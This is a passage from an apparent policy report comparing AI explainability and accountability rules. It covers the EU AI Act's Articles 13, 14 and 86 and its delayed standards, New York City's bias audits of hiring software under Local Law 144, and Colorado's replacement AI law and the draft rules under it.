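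| Article | Who must act | For whom | Main duty | Terms left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Deployer | Design a system whose output the deployer can interpret, and supply instructions | "sufficiently transparent"; "appropriate type and degree of transparency" |
| 14 | Developer, with some measures left to the deployer | The people who oversee the system | Make it possible to understand, override and stop the system | "effectively overseen"; "as appropriate and proportionate" |
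| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | "clear and meaningful"; "main elements" |

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what the instructions must contain. The bank's supplier would have to state the model's purpose, its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people's rights. The supplier would also have to describe the model's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier whose model has no such ability might argue that the clause does not apply.

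It would still have to make the output interpretable, which can mean at least two things here. Suppose the model gives an applicant a score of 12. In one sense, a loan officer can interpret the score if she knows that it means a 12 per cent risk of default. In another, she can interpret it only if she knows why the model chose 12 instead of 4. A footnote in the manual would be enough for the first sense, but the second might require SHAP values or a readable model.

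The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. That requirement is sensible, given the experiment in which narrative explanations made evaluators less likely to challenge an AI that was wrong. But the Act does not specify how to test whether a reviewer is really exercising judgement.

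The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. The EU or a national government can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate, so the exception covers many of the cases where a false match could do the most harm.

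Article 86 gives rights to the person affected. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the conditions: the deployer must have based its decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. There are three exceptions:

- systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply;
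- uses that other EU or national law exempts;
- cases in which EU law already provides the same right.

Under the last exception, Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. Article 86 is therefore most useful when a loan officer made the final decision but relied on a score, because the GDPR may not cover that situation.

The Act does not specify whether a list of four factors would be "clear and meaningful", or whether the applicant should learn what would have changed the result. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC (2026) argues that the explanation must at least show her whether she has grounds for a complaint. It asks for official guidelines that encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants deployers that refuse to explain a decision to give their reasons within a short deadline.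 BEUC warns that without such guidance, the right could become "a purely formal obligation".

Some of that guidance is already appearing nationally. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), advises companies on Article 86 and describes an explanation as often necessary before someone can claim compensation or go to court. The manual can help companies that want to comply, but it is not binding.

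Articles 13 and 86 are also poorly coordinated. Article 13 requires a developer to provide enough transparency for the deployer to meet its duties under one section of the Act, but Article 86 is not in that section. Parliament's version had expressly tied the explanation to Article 13. Under the final text, a developer could argue that it gave the bank everything it needed to operate and oversee the model, even if the bank could not explain a refusal to a customer.

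### How standards are meant to fill the gap

The Act relies on harmonised standards to provide the missing detail. A developer that follows one gets a legal presumption that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. It can choose another method, but has to show that it is good enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption applies only after the Commission has checked that a published standard accurately reflects the law and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

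In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects, including transparency and human oversight. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Many of these experts work for companies that the standards will affect. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Trade union and consumer organisations can take part but cannot vote.

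Companies have good reason to be on the standards committee, because they know which tests are practical. But engineering can only partly settle how much a bank should know about a model before using it to refuse people loans. Parliament and national governments left that question open, and an unelected committee now has to settle much of it.

Outsiders cannot easily follow the work. Drafts are confidential until a public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025). During the enquiry, anyone in a member country may comment, even without belonging to a national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness, according to her office's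 *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The committee originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. CEN's catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, gives the current draft a narrower title, "Part 1: Logging", and a due date of February 2025. The draft went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026. Logs help reconstruct an old decision, which was one of the difficulties in the Austrian credit case, but they do not establish how well a deployer must understand the output.

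The committee has also been adapting an international standard, ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information people may need about an AI system. A developer could use it as a checklist for disclosure, but it does not specify how much disclosure is enough.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked the committee for standards 14 months before the EU published the Act, so the experts were drafting to a text that was still changing. They also needed many national delegations to agree, and they could not simply copy international standards, which deal mostly with risks to an organisation and much less with people's rights.

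The first deadline for the standards was April 2025. According to a presentation in the Council of the EU's files, the Commission then moved it to August 2026, the month when most high-risk duties were due to start. By that point the committee expected to deliver in the second half of 2026. Even if it had met the new deadline, developers would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects in September 2025 unless they served the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports. In October they made a more controversial decision: if a draft did well enough at the enquiry stage, they would publish it without a final vote. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they call this "an exceptional and temporary measure"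 and promise to address the comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. A consumer group that first sees a draft at the enquiry stage could therefore point out a serious flaw and still see the standard published with it.

The first major result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management. It covers how a developer organises its work, for example who is responsible for checking a system. Its approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, when CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as "Not Harmonized". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it came into force as a standard. The standards on transparency and human oversight are unfinished, so a company could follow EN 18286 and still not know what "sufficiently transparent" means.

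None of these standards will define a "clear and meaningful" explanation under Article 86 either. The presumption of compliance covers the requirements for high-risk systems, but Article 86 places a separate duty on deployers. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 13 and 14, but its list of required guidelines does not mention Article 86.

### Authorities without enough experts

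Unclear standards are a bigger problem when the authority enforcing them lacks technical staff. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes national authorities as having "limited to no technical expertise in AI assessment depending on the country". The authorities know the law, but they need practical methods for judging whether a system is transparent or whether a person can oversee it. This assessment comes from the researchers' work on testing AI systems in Luxembourg, not from a survey of all 27 EU countries.

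An authority in this position can check whether the instructions for a credit model exist, but it may be unable to tell whether they are accurate. A standard that gave it specific things to test would help. A vague one might make matters worse, because an inspector with little technical knowledge would struggle to reject a system with all the required paperwork. Credit is partly an exception, because financial supervisors generally enforce the Act against banks and already have staff who examine models.

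### The fight over delay

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They argued that companies could not prepare for rules whose details did not yet exist. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed one.

The Commission's proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the national governments dropped the link and kept the deadlines as fixed dates. This was an improvement, because under the Commission's version delays in the standards committee could have postponed these duties, and some of the companies represented on the committee would have benefited.

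The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which it says would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 or 86.

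Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time but still had to tell customers from August 2026 when they were dealing with a chatbot. In *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026), Gibson Dunn likewise advised companies that most of the Act's disclosure duties for chatbots and AI-generated content would start on time. The EU thus kept most of the duties to disclose the use of AI on schedule, which are relatively easy to meet, and postponed the duty to make high-risk systems understandable.

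Civil society groups objected that people would be exposed for longer to systems that legislators had already classed as high-risk. They also feared that companies would learn to wait for deadlines to be postponed instead of preparing for them. The EU's data protection authorities shared some of these concerns. In January 2026 they asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, including some on transparency.

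Academic criticism also came from the opposite direction. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has delayed the requirements without correcting this. Her objection is compatible with that of the civil society groups on one point: delaying an unclear duty does not make it clearer. If the transparency standard is still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to make the same case for a second postponement.

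The case for the first delay was reasonable, since Patrick Hall's worry about paying for the wrong explanation technique applied here too. But the EU could have delayed only the duties that depend on standards. A deployer can tell an applicant that it used a credit score, and which facts about her counted most, without a European standard. Lenders in the United States have for decades given reasons for their decisions.

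### When Article 86 takes effect

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only part of the Act and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But people probably cannot rely on it until 2 December 2027. It covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk does not apply before then. Someone refused a loan could argue that Annex III already names credit scoring, but the bank's reading of the text would be stronger.

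Some applicants may have to wait longer. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. If a developer sells even one copy of a credit model in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers deployers, so a bank using that model might owe no explanation under Article 86 in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

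The effect on lending depends on what counts as a significant change of design. Banks regularly retrain their credit models on new data, so if retraining counts, most models will soon come under the Act. If only a switch to a new type of model counts, banks have a reason to keep their old models. Until the Act applies, loan applicants have to rely on the GDPR.

### Liability, where agreement failed

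The Act lets authorities fine companies, but it does not give an injured person a right to compensation. The Commission had also asked about compensation in 2020, and 61 per cent of those who answered wanted to amend the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. Support was highest among civil society groups, at 74 per cent, compared with 62 per cent among small and medium-sized firms and 32 per cent among large companies. Opinion on a new AI law was split in much the same way.

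In September 2022 the Commission proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue a company whose fault had led an AI system to cause harm. A court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved a relevant fault, the court could have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

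For a developer, the relevant faults included breaching the transparency and human oversight rules that became Articles 13 and 14. An applicant who suspected discrimination could have cited a supplier's failure to make its model interpretable in her claim for damages. The proposal would therefore have let claimants, as well as national authorities, enforce those articles.

Technology industry associations opposed the directive, arguing that the AI Act and the revised product rules already covered the main risks and that a third law would add cost and legal uncertainty. Several governments had similar doubts, and a member of Parliament drafting one committee's opinion called the directive premature and unnecessary. BEUC supported it but thought consumers would still have too much to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement,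 and it formally withdrew it that October. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the directive, accused the Commission of giving in to industry.

The revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and EU countries have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that go on sale after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive therefore eases the burden of proof for opaque systems without requiring anyone to explain how they work.

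The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A patient could use it if a defect caused diagnostic software to miss a tumour. The woman who could not borrow against her home would have no claim under it, because neither a purely financial loss nor discrimination is enough. She would have to sue under data protection, anti-discrimination or national liability law, and in many of those cases she would have to find out for herself what the model had done.

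## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires employers to have an outsider calculate how often their hiring software selects people of each race and sex, and to publish the figures. It does not require anyone to explain the software. An auditor can count a model's results without understanding the model, so the law avoids the disputes over SHAP, counterfactuals and readable models. The main dispute was over which software the law covered.

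### What employers have to do

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) details the duties, which the department began enforcing on 5 July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Such a tool might score candidates, rank their CVs or recommend whom to interview. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the law excludes spam filters, calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools.

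The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

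NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, objected to the ten-day notice period in a comment on the city's rulemaking page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one year and feared that waiting would prolong staff shortages. Employers can avoid the wait by keeping a permanent notice on their website, but someone who applies through a job board may never see it.

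The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, though the employer does not have to provide one. In *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, given for the New York Civil Liberties Union, Schwarz (2023) called this "an empty protection". The law also gives rejected candidates no right to reasons, although borrowers who are refused a loan can find out the main ones. Job applicants learn only that software was involved and what it assessed.

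### The impact ratio

If a tool selects 60 of 120 men and 40 of 100 women for interviews, the selection rates are 60/120 = 0.5 and 40/100 = 0.4. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest group's rate, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the women in this example just reach the usual threshold. But this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the department's examples, an audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although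 it might face a claim under discrimination law.

Another of the department's examples shows why the combinations matter. Women have a ratio of 0.98 compared with men, and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. Such ratios can change a lot with a single selection. The tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, and one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they justify this and publish the group's numbers.

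If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, objected that employers usually set a much higher cut-off. For example, if a tool scores 100 men and 100 women and 50 of each are above the median, the ratio between the groups' rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the rates are 0.16 and 0.04 and the ratio is 0.25. Credo AI wanted auditors to report ratios at several cut-offs, which they could calculate from the same data, but the final rule requires only the ratio at the median.

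Credo AI also pointed out that a tool and a recruiter could each have a ratio of 0.81 but produce an overall ratio of 0.66, because the two ratios multiply. An audit of the tool alone would not show the lower overall ratio.

### How the definition narrowed

| Version | How much the tool must influence the decision |
|---|---|
| Law, 2021 | It must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion |
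| First draft rule, September 2022 | Its output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or "overrule or modify" conclusions based on other factors |
| Second draft, December 2022 | The same, but without "or modify" |
| Final rule, April 2023 | The same as the second draft |

More than 240 people attended the hearing on the second draft in January 2023, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The department published many of the letters it received in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

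Some employers' groups thought the definition was still too broad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the law to apply only when the tool's output was the sole factor. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, asked the department in its *Comments regarding the revised rule* (2023) to exclude skills tests and personality assessments. Software vendors were more satisfied. In its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023), Workday urged the department to keep the new definition. ADP, which sells payroll and recruitment services, had praised the first draft for leaving out supplementary uses of machine learning.

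Auditors thought the definition would exclude most of the tools they knew. BABL AI, an auditing firm, said it was "extremely rare" for an employer to use a tool in any of the three ways. Recruiters typically see a score next to a CV and other information, so an employer can say that the score was just one consideration. Auditors had a commercial interest in a broader law, but groups that don't sell audits made the same objection. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that employers could avoid the law by calling a tool's output a recommendation, even if managers always followed it.

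Data & Society asked how anyone would measure which factor counted most. The rule covers a score that counts for only 20 per cent of a decision if eight other factors count for 10 per cent each, but not one that counts for 49 per cent if an interview counts for 51 per cent. Schwarz noted that an employer could use two equally weighted tools and have neither audited. Most employers probably never assign such weights, so they must decide for themselves whether the law applies. Colorado's legislators later had to find their own test for when software influences a decision.

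The department did widen the definition in one respect. The final rule dropped the second draft's requirement that developers refine the model with training and testing data or a similar technique. But a computer must still choose at least some of the inputs and their weights, so the rule probably does not cover a program that counts keywords from a recruiter's fixed list.

### Who may audit, and how

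The first draft let employers use their own staff as auditors, provided those staff had not helped develop or use the tool. The second draft banned this, and Workday, SHRM, ADP and the Chamber all objected. They argued that insiders knew the systems better or would cost less, and Workday added that outside auditors had no respected professional body to set criteria or deal with misconduct. Insiders had no such body either, and they also depended on the employer for their jobs. The department kept the ban.

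The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, asked the department to set professional standards for auditors. A member of the public who signed himself Chris made a similar point on the rulemaking page, writing that auditing was becoming an industry with its own economic interests and that auditors might favour large clients. The final rule defines independence but does not require auditors to have any qualification. It also lets them decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

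An audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. ADP welcomed this because it saves small firms from paying for separate audits. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a combined audit is less likely to show what happens at any one employer. Suppose ten employers receive the same number of applications from men and women and select men at the same rate. If one employer selects women at half that rate and the other nine select women at the same rate as men, the combined ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95, and all ten may publish that figure.

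### How many audits appeared

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because they might have used no hiring software or decided that theirs had too little influence on hiring decisions to be covered. An outsider could not tell which, a situation the paper called "null compliance".

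Gerchick and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software treats groups equally, because an employer with an embarrassing result had good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it.

Gerchick and colleagues ran their own search for audits from July 2023 to November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which removed the earlier figures. The researchers found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. Comparing the two figures overstates non-compliance, because that software does not always score people and not all of these companies hire in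 New York. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, whose New York affiliate had criticised the rules, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

They also found that missing information about race and sex could hide a low ratio. Suppose that, in the earlier example, another 20 applicants did not state their sex and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 0.33, and the ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. The rule requires employers to publish how many people are missing from the calculation, but not how the tool treated them.

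Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Auditors said they had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and worried that the law's vagueness would let dishonest firms pick favourable data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also reported problems with data reliability and the choice of metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas, an auditing company that built software to automate these audits. This gave them reason to support the law, but they still urged other cities to correct its limitations.

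### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The instances were only potential breaches because a missing audit breaks the law only if the law covers the employer's tool. Even so, the difference suggests that the department missed problems it could have found.

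DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's reviews of companies and its handling of complaints. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Applicants in those cases often did not know that software had screened them and so had no reason to complain, which made employers that ignored the law completely harder to catch than those that posted an incomplete audit.

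The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department has since gained more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. In October, The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) that the city was developing a more concrete strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers.

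More inspectors could find employers that failed to post a required audit, but they could do little about employers whose tools fall outside the law's definition, which only the department or the City Council can change. Illinois has taken a different approach since 1 January 2026. Its amended Human Rights Act requires employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibits them from using it to discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

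### What the law achieved

Few of the employers and vendors who commented opposed audits in principle. Workday supported the law's aim, and SHRM's complaints concerned scope, cost and method. But employers still published few audits, because they could decide that the law did not cover them. The published audits were hard to compare because auditors had no common standard for choosing data or dealing with gaps in it. Audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models also need such a standard.

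The city could fix the first problem fairly simply by requiring every employer that scores or ranks applicants with software to publish either an audit or a statement of why it is exempt, much as PwC proposed to the NTIA for outside assurance. If such an employer published neither, an inspector would know it had broken the rule. For the second problem, Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard audit format and a central archive, which would at least keep old results from disappearing.

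The law's defenders can fairly say it produced information that barely existed before. In January 2023 a coalition of civil rights and community groups told the mayor that clear information about bias in hiring tools was "almost never available to employers, job candidates, or the public". Within two years researchers had a public dataset of 116 audits. The law also created a first market for such audits, and auditors began proposing criteria for their own work, as in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). This supports Goodman's argument that requiring audits helps the auditing profession develop, though after three years of compulsory audits the profession still has no agreed standard.

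Nobody collects comparable figures on recruiters who work without software. A commenter on the rulemaking page, who gave his name as Tim, argued that a person who rejects a CV after ten seconds is often biased and keeps no record of the reason. Local Law 144 does not require an audit of that recruiter, so an employer can avoid the audit by going back to screening without software, which may be less fair and is certainly harder to check.

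## Colorado's AI law and its replacement

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Like New York City's law, it covered hiring, but it also covered loans, housing, insurance, health care and several other areas. The state never enforced it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the duties to prevent discrimination but keeps several rights for people who receive an adverse decision. How much those people will learn depends largely on rules that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, was still revising in October.

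### The two laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was mainly about "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race or age. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology", a term broad enough to include some software that few people would call AI.

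| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools it covers | Those whose output helps make a decision and could alter it | Those whose output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programmes and impact assessments | Required of deployers, with relief for some that have fewer than 50 employees | None |
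| Reports to the attorney general | Required after discovering discrimination | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Enough to complete an impact assessment | Uses, limits, types of training data, and what deployers need to explain decisions |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role; details of the tool and data on request |
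| Correcting data | Incorrect personal data | The same, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Main exemptions | Insurers under Colorado's own algorithm rules; banks under equivalent supervision; some health care uses | The same insurers; most health care decisions; federally regulated medical devices; fraud prevention |
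| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defence for firms that find and fix a breach and follow a recognised risk framework | Attorney general only; 60 days to fix a breach where possible, until 2030 |
| Liability between firms | No rule | Courts divide fault in discrimination cases |

The 2026 Act keeps a weaker duty to explain. The 2024 Act required deployers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the disclosure section of the 2026 Act omits that phrase. A landlord could arguably comply by writing to an applicant that it had turned her down and that an employee had considered her tenant-screening score and references. She would learn how the landlord decided, but not what counted against her. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the things the new law leaves out.

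The new Act is stronger on dividing responsibility between developers and deployers, an issue that had split the NTIA's commenters. If a rejected applicant wins a discrimination case, the court divides the fault between the two firms. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Under the new Act, a contract also generally cannot make one firm pay for the other's discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a large vendor cannot use its standard terms to pass its share of the damages on to a small landlord.

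Private parties cannot sue under the Act itself over a missing or inaccurate explanation. Only the attorney general can act on one, and the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department can also use other staff, and the law will be in force for only half of that budget year, but this is still very little for a law that covers employers, landlords and lenders across the state.

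### Why Colorado replaced the first law

The National Law Review reports that Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. He objected to its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, and soon formed a working group to propose changes. Industry also pushed hard for changes.

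The legislature could not agree on a revision in time, so in an August 2025 special session it moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as Werner (2024) notes in an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. The EU later also postponed its duties for high-risk AI.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Under the order, the Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to list the most burdensome ones. States that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in the order, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one gave Colorado legislators reason to expect a federal lawsuit.

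In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group finished a draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. The draft borrowed its terms from data privacy law and covered tools that "materially influence" a decision. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a higher bar than the 2024 Act's test, because a score has to affect the decision rather than merely be capable of changing it.

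In April, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 Act. Weiser agreed to hold off, and on 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Legislators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and both houses had passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties.

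The lawsuit may explain the hurry, but not the design of the new law, because the working group had proposed its central definitions before the lawsuit. The federal order and nearly two years of lobbying came early enough to influence those definitions, and the governor had wanted a simpler law even before the order and the lobbying.

### Which decisions count

The attorney general has to write rules on explanations, correction and human review, and may clarify what "materially influence" means. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) asked the public to choose between two standards.

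Suppose a landlord choosing tenants gives a software score 30 per cent of the weight and income and references the other 70 per cent. Standard 1 exempts only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor, so the landlord would have to explain a rejection. Standard 2 can exempt a factor if independent factors played a significantly larger role, so the landlord might have no obligation to the applicant. Standard 2 would still cover more than New York City's rule, which generally excludes a score that another factor outweighs even slightly.

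Both standards presume that a score influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer can then rebut this presumption. Under Standard 1, it might show that a manager recorded her own judgement before seeing the score, which an investigator could check from the file's timestamp. Under Standard 2, it might show that she analysed substantial other information, that this information supported the decision, and that she had the knowledge and authority to decide. This is harder to check, because a manager who sees a low score and then spends 30 seconds on the rest of the application could sincerely believe that she reviewed it independently.

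CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had already asked for a narrow test in July, recommending that the Act should not apply to general-purpose AI tools where a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. The Act already excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. That exclusion could matter a great deal to a job applicant if a tool's summary of her CV omits her best job.

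The US Chamber of Commerce also supported Standard 2. In its September submission, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber argued that Standard 1 would cover almost any output that a decision-maker reviewed and happened to agree with. The department then chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber welcomed the choice but wanted the department to remove the presumption's reference to decisions "consistent with the outcome". It pointed out that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool would trigger the presumption.

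Agreement alone does not prove influence, but the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the deployer has the files. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant or an investigator would have to prove what went on in a manager's mind.

The Chamber also wanted to exclude simple cut-offs, such as automatic rejection below a certain income, because software that applies them exercises no discretion. This would exempt some of the decisions that are easiest to explain, since a landlord who rejects everyone earning less than $50,000 can state that rule in one sentence.

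Three advocacy groups, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, had the opposite concern. They called the draft rules a positive step but warned that deployers could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, repeated the warning at the public hearing on 26 October. Standard 2 is an obvious candidate for this, because a deployer can prepare for it by writing a procedure that calls for independent review, whether or not busy staff follow it.

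### How specific an explanation must be

In August the attorney general's draft put the principal reasons back. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a deployer would have to state them accurately and specifically, and could not just refer to its internal standards. It would also have to disclose:

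- any score or inference behind the decision, and the personal data that produced it;
- any fact that led to automatic rejection;
- any missing information that prevented a decision in the applicant's favour.

For example, a landlord who doubled a tenant's deposit because software gave her a risk score of 82 out of 100 would have to tell her the risk score and that it came from her rental history and credit score. She could check both, but she would not learn how much each contributed or what risk score would have meant a normal deposit.

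The draft's sample letters are similarly brief. In one, a college offers to cover only half of a student's tuition fees, citing income, bank statements and school grades, but not whether the income was too high or the grades too low. Regulation B allows equally brief credit notices, and the Colorado Act lets lenders add the information it requires to those notices instead of sending a second letter.

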